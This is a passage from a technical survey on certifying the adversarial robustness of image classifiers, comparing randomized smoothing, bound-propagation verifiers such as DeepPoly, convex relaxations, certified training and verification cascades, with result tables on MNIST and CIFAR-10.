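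*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching result for a large class of noise distributions that perturb each pixel independently. The largest l-infinity radius that smoothing with these distributions can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Within the family of generalised Gaussian distributions, none improves on ordinary Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.

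On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, certifying ε = 8/255 with p = 0.99 requires a σ of about 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 for full-size ImageNet images. The standard deviation of the ImageNet noise would be about five times the full brightness range.

These results limit the noise, but accuracy may suffer less if neighbouring pixels carry the same information. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose every pixel of a 56 by 56 image becomes a block of 4 by 4 identical pixels. Averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The l2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, and the certified ε stays the same. In real images the extra pixels are not exact copies, so the gain in tolerance would be smaller.

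Later work has looked for ways around the barrier, with limited success for l-infinity. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names two candidates, reducing the input's dimension first or sampling from two noise distributions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) addresses a related limit on the l2 radius, so its certificate still has to be converted to l-infinity. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that adjusting σ to each input cannot give a larger certified radius than constant noise with the same σ and p at the original input. SortNet avoids the barrier because its certificate relies on the structure of the network, whereas smoothing has to work for any base classifier.

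### Cost and guarantee compared

| | Lipschitz certificate | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Bound the constant once, and usually train a special network | Train a base classifier on noisy images |
| Cost per input | One evaluation | About 100,000 evaluations |
| Cost per extra ε | One comparison | One comparison |
| What it proves | The network itself is robust | The smoothed classifier is robust, with 99.9% confidence |
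| Natural norm | Whichever norm the constant uses, including l-infinity | l2 |
| Main loss of precision | An overestimated constant, or accuracy given up to keep it small | The factor √d for l-infinity budgets |

The extra comparison takes almost no computation only if the network and σ stay the same. In the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave the best result at an l2 radius of 0.5, and σ = 1 gave the best result at a radius of 3, with a certified accuracy of 12%. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%. The SortNet figures above likewise come from networks trained separately for each budget. A single network still gives a valid radius for every image, but at budgets far from the one used in training, it may certify a much smaller fraction of images than the best achievable.

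## How much precision is lost when the cost is fixed?

A verifier that does a fixed amount of computation is sound at every perturbation budget ε but not complete. It returns "unknown" for some robust inputs, usually for a larger share of them as ε grows. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, whose critical radius is 0.6, intervals prove robustness up to ε = 0.3 and linear bounds up to about 0.467. Between 0.467 and 0.6, both methods return "unknown", and allowing them more time does not change the result.

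As the budget ε grows, the number of robust test images that a verifier fails to prove robust rises and then falls. Suppose the verifier's certified radius is always the same fraction q of the critical radius, and the critical radii are spread evenly between 0 and R. At budget ε, a share 1 − ε/R of the images is robust, and the verifier proves this for a share 1 − ε/(qR). It therefore misses a share ε(1 − q)/(qR). This share grows in proportion to ε until ε = qR, where the verifier proves nothing and misses 1 − q of all images. Beyond that point it shrinks, because fewer images are robust. With the values of q from the small network, the peak is 22% of the images for linear bounds and 50% for intervals.

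### Why no fixed-cost method is complete

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false, no sound method that makes one pass of bound propagation can prove every robust input for every ReLU network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, while the work in one pass grows only polynomially with the size of the network. If a sound one-pass method proved every robust input, a counterexample would exist whenever it found no proof, so the method would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

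A similar argument rules out any guarantee that the error stays small. The section on branch and bound described a network built from a logical formula, with inputs near 0 for false and near 1 for true. At ε = 0.5, its minimum margin is zero if some assignment satisfies the formula. If none does, and each clause names three different variables, the minimum is at least 1:

1. Round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded assignment must violate some clause.
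2. In that clause, t1, t2 and t3 are the distances between the three inputs and their rounded values. The variable terms of the margin therefore add up to at least t1 + t2 + t3.
3. The clause's own neuron adds at least 1 − t1 − t2 − t3, and no other term is negative.

A lower bound that was always less than 1 below the true minimum would therefore be positive exactly when the formula has no solution. No polynomial-time method can guarantee such a bound unless P = NP. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of zero for every formula of this kind, so a verifier that uses it returns "unknown" for all of them.

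Roth points out that computing exact pre-activation bounds is as hard as answering the whole query. Similarly, Tjandraatmadja and Anderson note that finding the tightest relaxation for an entire network is no easier than verifying the network.

The result concerns the worst case as networks grow. For any single network, even checking all 2^U on/off combinations is a fixed, though enormous, amount of work. Difficulty also depends on the perturbation budget, since the triangle relaxation decides the formula network immediately at every ε below 0.5. Only measurements can show how often a fixed-runtime method fails on the networks people train, and how much precision it loses.

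### Where linear bounds are exact

If no neuron is unstable, linear bound propagation loses no precision, because each ReLU's upper and lower bounding lines coincide with the function. In the small network, this holds up to ε = 0.2.

In larger networks, this range ends at a very small ε. If 1,000 first-layer neurons had threshold budgets spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the first of them would become unstable at about ε = 0.0001. However, an unstable neuron does not always cause an error in the final bound, as neuron 2 of the small network showed.

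Salman and colleagues describe how an error in one layer can lead to another in the next. The second-layer neuron z3 from the section on linear programs is an example. At ε = 0.5 it is always on, but because of the error in the first layer, linear bounds put its range at −0.1 to 2.2, so the verifier treats it as unstable. The resulting triangle adds a vertical error of up to 0.096, which the next layer multiplies by its weights.

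The loss depends on more than depth. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson ran DeepPoly on the first 1,000 MNIST test images for four fully connected networks. With 100 neurons per layer and ε = 0.026, it verified 160 images on the network with five hidden layers and 182 on the one with eight. With 200 neurons per layer and ε = 0.015, it verified 292 images on the five-layer network and 259 on the eight-layer one. Because the effect of three extra layers differed between the pairs, the results suggest that differences in the weights mattered at least as much as depth.

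### The limits of interval analysis

Interval bounds can be loose even when every neuron is stable. In the small network at ε = 0.1, they give a lower bound of 0.8 on the margin instead of the exact 1.0, because they add the two effects of x2 instead of letting them cancel.

When every neuron in a network is on, intervals are exact if and only if, for each input, the products of the weights along its paths to the margin all have the same sign. Random weights rarely meet this condition. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and each layer has N active neurons, every layer after the first multiplies the overestimate by about √(2N/π). For N = 100, this factor is about 8, so with five hidden layers and an output layer, the computed range of the margin would be about 32,000 times too wide.

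Training can push the paths towards a common sign, but only by restricting the network. If all paths from each input have the same sign, intervals are exact at every budget, even with unstable neurons, because one corner of the box is the worst case for every neuron. But the margin must then either always rise or always fall as a given pixel gets brighter. That is a severe restriction for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the same pixel may be part of the stroke in one image of a 7 and background in another.

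More precise relaxations can analyse more functions exactly, but they also have limits. The 2023 paper on the expressivity of ReLU networks under convex relaxations proves that, for some simple functions of several inputs that are convex and monotone, no ReLU network can be analysed exactly with even the best single-neuron relaxation.

Singh and colleagues ran interval analysis and DeepPoly on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On average, interval analysis verified 23% of the images and DeepPoly verified 74%.

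### Certified fractions at larger budgets

In the paper that introduced DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues compared it with DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding images the network misclassified. One percentage point in the table is therefore roughly one image.

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
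| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |
| Fully connected with tanh, MNIST | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| Fully connected with sigmoid, MNIST | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |

On the convolutional networks, DeepZ and DeepPoly prove nearly the same share of images robust at the smaller budgets, but the gap widens as ε grows. The same is true of a smaller convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI. DeepZ proves slightly more images than DeepPoly up to ε = 0.10, but at 0.12 it proves only 53%, compared with 70% for DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues also counted unstable neurons in two fully connected ReLU networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every budget.

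When two sound verifiers run on the same network at the same ε, any difference in their results must come from precision. On the sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, at least 57% of the images are robust but not verified by DeepZ.

The percentages in a column fall as ε grows because some images are no longer robust and because the bounds become too loose to verify others that still are. Both causes contribute to DeepPoly's drop from 97% to 43% on the large MNIST network by ε = 0.3. The table doesn't show how much is due to each, because it includes no results from an attack or an exact verifier.

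### Separating lost precision from lost robustness

Salman and colleagues make the missing comparison on small fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained four of these networks to have tight linear-program bounds, each for its own ε. The mixed-integer solver settled every image within an hour, so the true share of robust images is known. The bound-propagation method in this table is Wong and Kolter's, from the same family as Fast-Lin. All shares except those in the last column are percentages of the whole test set.

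| ε | Truly robust | Proved by linear programs | Proved by bound propagation | Share of robust images missed by bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 63.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 40.2% | 39.8% | 33.2% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 16.8% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 28% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of images proved robust by bound propagation falls by 70 percentage points, and the share that are robust falls by 69. Almost all of the fall in proved images therefore comes from the networks being less robust, partly because they are less accurate. The network trained for 0.4 misclassifies 68% of unaltered images. Bound propagation still misses a larger fraction of the robust images as the budget grows, reaching more than a quarter at 0.4. The linear programs show no such trend and miss at most 3.3%.

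The results differ for a normally trained network with the same architecture. Every row here uses the same network, but the exact solver often ran out of time, so the true share of robust images lies between the second and third columns.

| ε | Without a known counterexample | Proved by the exact solver | Proved by linear programs | Proved by bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
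| 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

On this network, the exact solver returns "unknown" for more images as the budget grows, from 3% at ε = 0.02 to 41% at 0.05. The share of images that are robust but that bound propagation fails to verify can therefore only be given as a range. It is 22% to 25% of all images at 0.02 and 27% to 55% at 0.03, so it rose whatever the status of the undecided images. At 0.05 the range is 5% to 46%, which is too wide to show whether the expected fall has begun. With a one-hour limit, the exact solver loses much of its advantage at the largest budget.

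For a larger network, an attack and a stronger verifier can at least narrow the range. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson tested a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with the same architecture and training method as the large one in the DeepPoly paper. Of the first 1,000 images, DeepPoly left 348 unproved:

- The network misclassified 169 of them or an attack found a counterexample.
- At least 119 were robust, because a tighter method proved 771 images in total against DeepPoly's 652.
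- The remaining 60 are undecided.

At this budget, lost precision therefore accounts for between a third and half of the failures. On the five-layer network from the earlier comparison with PRIMA, the share is between 42% and 81%. The lower bound is 42% because at least 350 of the 840 images that DeepPoly failed to verify were robust.

The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN in the 2026 verification competition is newer evidence, but it is less direct because it does not show how the loss of precision changes with ε.

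### The single-neuron barrier

As explained earlier, no method that relaxes each activation separately can beat the best linear program with one triangle per neuron. This barrier also applies to Lagrangian duality, even though that method starts from the exact network. The verifier lets each neuron's output differ from the ReLU of its input and adds the difference, multiplied by a weight, to the margin. For any choice of weights, the minimum of this new expression is a valid lower bound, and the verifier can adjust the weights to raise it. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this method is the same as that of the separate relaxations for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. In the two-neuron network, the barrier is at 0.467.

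"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measures the barrier by solving the linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For ten images per dataset, it compares the certified radius with the smallest budget at which PGD found a counterexample. This PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks trained normally or on attacks, less than 1.5 times on networks trained for tight linear-program bounds, and 1.5 to 2 times on the CIFAR-10 networks.

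Part of this gap could come from PGD missing counterexamples at smaller budgets. That part is probably small, at least for networks like the four with exact results, where PGD overestimated the share of robust images by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

The barrier limits what extra computation can achieve with this type of relaxation. On the normally trained network at ε = 0.03, moving from bound propagation to the best linear programs raised the share of proved images from 24% to 34%, while the exact solver proved 51%.

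### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

Methods can pass the barrier by considering several neurons together, as kPoly and PRIMA do, or by splitting into cases. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson pass it while relaxing one neuron at a time, by keeping the neuron's inputs separate instead of combining them into a single pre-activation.

In the small network at ε = 0.5, neuron 1 outputs y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.4). The triangle's upper line, written in terms of the inputs, is 0.7x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.7. Keeping the inputs separate gives two constraints:

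y1 ≤ x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.7 and y1 ≤ 0.4x1 + x2 + 0.7.

Both constraints hold at the four corners of the box, and because the ReLU of a weighted sum is convex, they hold everywhere in it. The triangle's line is their average, so it is never tighter than both. At the worst corner, (0.5, −0.5), the triangle allows y1 to reach 0.7, while the second constraint limits it to 0.4, its true value.

If the verifier uses this second constraint for neuron 1 and keeps the old line for neuron 2, the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.8 − 1.3x1 − 0.1x2. Its minimum, now at the corner (0.5, 0.5), is 0.1, which proves the input robust, whereas the triangles gave −0.1. Replacing neuron 2's line in the same way raises the bound to 0.2, the true minimum. For this network, the relaxation is exact up to the critical radius of 0.6.

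The relaxation works less well in later layers because it treats the inputs to each neuron as independent, which is true only in the first layer. It can also require up to 1,260 constraints for a neuron with 10 inputs and up to about 5 × 10^30 for one with 100. The verifier never lists them all because, given a candidate worst point, it can find the constraint that this point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

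Tjandraatmadja and Anderson built two verifiers on this idea. As in the example, FastC2V runs a DeepPoly-style backward pass, finds the worst point, replaces the upper lines that this point violates, and runs the pass again. Their tests used one round of replacement, so the network's architecture still limits the amount of computation. OptC2V adds the constraints to linear programs instead. The table gives the number of images proved out of the first 1,000, with the mean time in seconds in brackets.

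| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Linear programs | OptC2V | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (51) | 429 (137) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19) | 223 (386) | 384 (759) | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25) | 344 (218) | 601 (403) | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57) | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 911 |
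| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23) | 436 (55) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16) | 743 (25) | 771 (102) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15) | 373 (38) | 398 (105) | 482 |

FastC2V took 2 to 14 times as long as DeepPoly and proved more images robust on every network. On six of the seven networks, it also proved more than the linear programs, in less time. The exception was the large convolutional network, trained with DiffAI, where the linear programs with ordinary triangles were already fairly precise. On the fully connected networks, even OptC2V proved only about half of the images that might be robust.

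### Does more computation always buy precision?

The comparison between FastC2V and linear programs shows that a slower method can be less precise. DeepPoly also took almost nine times as long as DeepZ on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.2, but verified one fewer image. The two methods use different lower lines for unstable neurons, and neither choice is better for every network.

Neuton's developers found the same when they combined methods. PolyZono carries DeepPoly's and DeepZ's bounds through the network together and keeps the tighter one at each step. It was about as precise as DeepPoly but took 1.6 times as long on a typical network. SkipPoly writes each ReLU's bounds in terms of neurons two layers back, so it needs fewer substitutions. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

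The most direct evidence comes from a test of different stopping points for DeepPoly's backward pass. The depth at which precision stopped improving ranged from zero layers, where intervals alone did as well as the full method, to the whole network. Stopping at that depth cut runtime by up to a factor of 139 without lowering precision. The training method did not predict this depth, so a user has to find it by trying several values on each network.

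Each network was tested at only one budget, so the results do not show how the useful depth changes with ε. It may not change steadily, judging from the two-neuron network. Below ε = 0.3, intervals already prove the input robust, so the backward pass is unnecessary. Between 0.3 and 0.467, the proof requires the backward pass. Above 0.467, even the full backward pass fails to prove robustness, so the extra computation does not change the result.

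## Can exact verification be kept fast at larger budgets?

Exact verification can stay fast on a network trained to be easy to verify, but at best up to about the budget used in training. Beyond that, trying faster methods first saves time, and a time limit ends the remaining slow queries with the answer "unknown". A time limit therefore reduces precision, though usually less than a single pass does.

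### Training neurons to stay stable

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss. The product lu of a neuron's pre-activation bounds is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The number of unstable neurons changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so the penalty for each neuron is a smooth substitute:

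−tanh(1 + lu).

The penalty is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, neuron 1 has bounds −0.6 and 1.4 and a penalty of −0.16. Neuron 2, with bounds −0.2 and 1.8, is closer to being stable and has a penalty of −0.56.

For a first-layer neuron with value c at the original input and absolute weights that sum to S, the product lu equals c² − ε²S². Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving c away from zero or by shrinking the weights. For an unstable neuron, lu is minus twice the area of its triangle relaxation, so lowering the penalty tightens the relaxation even if the neuron stays unstable.

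The tanh is nearly flat for very unstable neurons. With bounds of −4 and 4, for example, lu is −16 and the gradient is almost zero. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises the smaller of |l| and u, which has the same slope however wide the bounds are.

Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparse (many are exactly zero). They penalised the sum of absolute weights and then set every weight below 0.001 to zero. This removes terms from the solver's constraints and reduces S. The next table shows the effect on a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one technique to those above it.

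| Training | Unstable neurons | Images proved | Mean solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks only | 1,518 | 19% | 2,970 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 505 | 82% | 22 |
| Small weights set to zero | 503 | 89% | 12 |
| ReLUs that rarely change state removed | 278 | 92% | 6.4 |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 94% | 0.49 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image instead of 120 seconds. Setting small weights to zero nearly halved the solving time but barely changed the number of unstable neurons, so sparsity itself speeds up solving.

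Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison at two larger budgets. The control networks use every technique except the stability penalty. Each row describes a separately trained network, verified at the budget used in its training.

| ε | Network | Unstable neurons | Setup time (s) | Solving time (s) | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | control | 278 | 9.6 | 6.43 | 91.6% | 2.9% |
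| 0.1 | with penalty | 101 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 94.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | control | 198 | 7.2 | 9.41 | 86.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | with penalty | 108 | 4.4 | 1.13 | 89.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | control | 161 | 5.1 | 11.80 | 78.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | with penalty | 102 | 4.3 | 2.78 | 80.7% | 1.0% |

As ε grew across the three budgets, the speedup in solving from the penalty shrank from 13 times to 8 and then 4. These figures exclude setup time, most of which is spent computing pre-activation bounds. With setup included, the speedup is between 2.4 and 3 times. Solving still took almost six times as long at ε = 0.3 as at 0.1, although the number of unstable neurons was practically the same. This is further evidence that the number of unstable neurons alone does not determine the runtime.

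On MNIST, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 51% to 40%. The verifier's counterexamples show that at most 23% of images are robust on the network trained with the penalty, compared with at most 33% on the control. The penalty therefore made the network easier to verify but may have made it less robust.

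### Certified training

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation box. The usual method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes this upper bound from interval bounds on the margins. If training succeeds, one interval pass proves many images robust, and the exact verifier has to run its search only on the rest.

Minimising this loss also stabilises neurons. A neuron that is off throughout the box outputs zero, so it adds no width to the next layer's intervals, whereas an active neuron passes on its full width. As *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) explains, training therefore tends to switch neurons off, and having too many off reduces what the network can learn. *Certified Training* (2022) describes an IBP-trained network in which 73% of the neurons were always off, 26% always on and 1.2% unstable.

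That paper introduced SABR, which propagates a smaller box around an attacked image. The smaller box may miss the worst input, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, and a verifier has to prove robustness after training. SABR left about three times as many unstable neurons as IBP, but a twentieth as many as adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, *CTBENCH* (2024) puts the share of unstable neurons between 1.0% and 1.3% for IBP and between 1.4% and 2.8% for SABR. In each range, the lower figure comes from sampling inputs in the box and the upper figure from interval bounds.

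Making a network's intervals tight reduces its accuracy. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that the restrictions this requires severely reduce ordinary accuracy, and that at budgets up to 0.005 they also reduce certified accuracy. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) links unstable neurons during training to the higher error of certified networks compared with networks trained on attacks. The loss of accuracy is large even with recent methods. The CIFAR-10 networks by Melis and colleagues are about 25 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images when trained for 8/255 than when trained for 2/255.

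All recent state-of-the-art methods are still built on intervals, according to Melis and colleagues. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compared four of these methods in 2026 after tuning each one systematically. Better tuning raised both ordinary and certified accuracy by about two percentage points on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and by more than one point for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Progress has stalled at 8/255, where plain IBP, first published in 2018, still gives some of the best trade-offs. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field. Tuning on separate images always gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

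### Budgets beyond the one used in training

Both kinds of training compute their bounds for a box of one size, so they can leave a neuron only just stable at that size. For example, a first-layer neuron with c = 1 and S = 9.5, trained for ε = 0.1, has a range of 0.05 to 1.95 at the training budget, but −0.045 to 2.045 at 0.11. If many neurons are like this, the number of unstable neurons jumps within a narrow range of budgets. Tjeng and colleagues saw such a jump just past 0.102 in a network trained for 0.1. Training also doesn't protect an image's true margin outside the training box, so many critical radii may lie just beyond it. Verification of Jia and Rinard's binarized MNIST networks also slowed down far more between 0.1 and 0.3 after training for 0.1 than after training for 0.3.

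One possible remedy is to train a network for a larger budget than the one to be verified. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.3 and verified them at three budgets, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 120 seconds. Their own method, here called consistency training, searches for altered images that change many neurons' behaviour and trains the network to respond to them as it does to the original. The method does not need pre-activation bounds.

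| Network | Training | ε | Stable neurons | Proved | Correct under attack | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | stability penalty | 0.1 | 68% | 96% | 98% | 4.0 |
| Small | stability penalty | 0.2 | 25% | 79% | 95% | 28 |
| Small | stability penalty | 0.3 | 2% | 7% | 89% | 94 |
| Small | consistency | 0.1 | 85% | 97% | 98% | 3.0 |
| Small | consistency | 0.2 | 65% | 92% | 96% | 7.3 |
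| Small | consistency | 0.3 | 48% | 60% | 91% | 48 |
| Large | consistency | 0.1 | 92% | 97% | 98% | 4.0 |
| Large | consistency | 0.2 | 69% | 46% | 96% | 68 |
| Large | consistency | 0.3 | 53% | 0% | 92% | 108 |

All three networks were quick to verify at a third of their training budget but not at the full budget. On the large network at a budget of 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved no images robust within the time limit, even though more than half of the neurons were stable and the attack failed on 92% of images.

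The comparison between the two training methods is less reliable, because Xiao and colleagues' own network for ε = 0.3 had only about 2% unstable neurons, while the network trained with their penalty in this table had 98%. Liu and colleagues may have used a weaker penalty or left out the sparsity techniques. Combining both methods on the small network raised the proved share at ε = 0.3 to 79% and cut the mean time to 8 seconds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 95.4%.

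### Trying cheap methods first

Users who cannot retrain a network can still change how they verify it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) looks for neurons that become stable during the search, as Clip-and-Verify does. A simpler approach is a cascade, which runs a cheap method on every input and an expensive one only on the inputs that remain undecided. If the methods take t1 and t2 seconds and a share p of inputs reaches the second, the average time is

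t1 + p·t2.

The budget affects this average mainly through p. With t1 = 1 and t2 = 300, the average is 55 seconds for p = 0.18 and 259 seconds for p = 0.86. A cascade never takes much longer than its slower method alone, but it saves little time once most inputs need that method.

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested a cascade called CRV on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons. The faster stage uses a bound based on linear programming. The slower stage uses a semidefinite program (SDP), which also constrains products of neurons' values and is usually tighter. The first network was trained with an SDP-based method and the second with linear-program bounds.

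| Network | ε | Proved by the cheap stage | Reach the SDP | SDP alone (min per image) | Cascade (min per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained | 0.10 | 42% | 58% | 329 | 191 |
| SDP-trained | 0.15 | 14% | 86% | 318 | 274 |
| SDP-trained | 0.20 | 14% | 86% | 296 | 254 |
| SDP-trained | 0.25 | 14% | 86% | 156 | 134 |
| LP-trained | 0.10 | 82% | 18% | 329 | 59 |
| LP-trained | 0.15 | 80% | 20% | 318 | 64 |
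| LP-trained | 0.20 | 78% | 22% | 296 | 65 |
| LP-trained | 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 156 | 34 |

On the SDP-trained network, the share of images that reach the SDP jumps from 58% to 86% once ε exceeds 0.10. On the other network, the share hardly changes because training already made the faster bound tight. Runtime falls at ε = 0.25 because the SDP stops at the first rival class it cannot rule out, which happens sooner for images that are clearly not robust.

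The highest reported saving, about 90%, is for the LP-trained network and a version of CRV that also drops low-impact SDP constraints. The baseline is very slow, at about five hours per image. The cascade times in the table look like estimates from the formula rather than separate measurements, because they equal the share of images times the average SDP time, and that average is identical for both networks.

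Adding stages can slow verification. One version of Maleki and Adibi's cascade tightens the SDP in steps, and on the SDP-trained network at a budget of 0.25 it was 13.5% slower than the full SDP alone. The loosest step proved nothing at budgets of 0.15 or above, so it only added runtime there.

CRV is also not exact, since both its stages are incomplete. At ε = 0.25, it proved 36% of images robust on the SDP-trained network, and an attack succeeded on 58%, which leaves 6% undecided.

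### Treating only a few neurons exactly

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) combines a short run of α,β-CROWN (10 seconds on small networks, 30 on larger ones) with a more precise second stage. The second stage computes new bounds layer by layer, using mixed-integer programs in which only a few neurons have a 0/1 variable and the rest keep their triangle relaxations. With K such variables, each program has at most 2^K cases, however many neurons are unstable. On a network with five hidden layers, K falls from about 48 for neurons in the second layer to about 6 in the fifth, and is about 14 for the output.

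To choose these few neurons, the method first solves the linear program with triangles only. It then measures how far each neuron's relaxed output is from its true ReLU value at that solution, and how much this error affects the neuron whose bound it is computing. In the two-neuron network it would choose neuron 1, which causes the whole error at that solution. Treating neuron 1 exactly has the same effect as splitting it in branch and bound, so one 0/1 variable is enough for a proof at ε = 0.5 but not at 0.55. A fixed K therefore limits both the computation and the budgets at which the method succeeds.

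The next table gives the share of images with neither a proof nor a counterexample, with the mean time per image in brackets. The DeepPoly column uses Tjandraatmadja and Anderson's results on the first 1,000 test images for networks of the same size. The other columns cover only the first 100, so small differences between them and the DeepPoly column mean little.

| MNIST network | ε | DeepPoly, one pass | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid |
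|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 68% (0.7 s) | 57% (6.9 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 61% (2.4 s) | 50% (6.5 s) | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 64% (1.4 s) | 63% (7.2 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 65% (5.6 s) | 56% (6.8 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |

Making the time limit 200 times as long increased the share of images settled by only 2 to 7 percentage points. If a search has to split on every branch, doubling the time allows one more split per branch, so 200 times as much time allows fewer than eight more. The hybrid left far fewer images undecided and took much less time. On two larger networks, it left 10% and 11% of images undecided and took about 400 seconds per image.

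The hybrid's advantage depends on how α,β-CROWN is set up. A refined version, which first tightens the bounds with mixed-integer programs, left 9% to 21% undecided on these four networks in 80 to 102 seconds, but it could not handle the larger two. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports that, with a 600-second limit, α,β-CROWN failed on only 92 of 960 images for a network with five layers of 100 neurons. König's runs used more powerful hardware and could also call a mixed-integer solver. Liao and colleagues tested each network at a single budget, so their results cannot show how the hybrid's advantage changes with ε.

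### What a time limit costs in precision

A time limit of T seconds per query caps the total runtime of N queries at N·T seconds, whatever the perturbation budget, but the verifier is no longer complete. As ε grows, it returns "unknown" for more of the robust inputs, so a larger budget reduces precision as well as increasing runtime.

Salman and colleagues' results for a normally trained MNIST network allow a direct comparison between exact search and a single pass of bound propagation. The second column below gives the images that bound propagation could not verify and that have no known counterexample. A single pass leaves these images undecided, and a cascade would send them to its slow stage. The last column gives the images still undecided after up to an hour of exact search.

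| ε | Undecided after one pass | Proved by the search | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 55% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 5% | 41% |

At ε = 0.02, the search decides almost every image that the single pass leaves undecided. At ε = 0.05, it decides only about one in nine of them, so an hour of computation gives nearly the same result as a single pass. Some of the images still undecided are probably not robust, so their share is an upper limit on the precision lost.

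A complete verifier that starts with bound propagation proves at least as much as that first pass alone, provided the pass finishes within the time limit. The search that follows is most useful at perturbation budgets where many images need it but few need a very long one.

Shorter time limits often make little difference to the results. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the set of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy unchanged. For one method at a budget of 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. The paper recommends designing certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify, rather than raising time limits to gain a few more proofs. The networks tested had all undergone certified training, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

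### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

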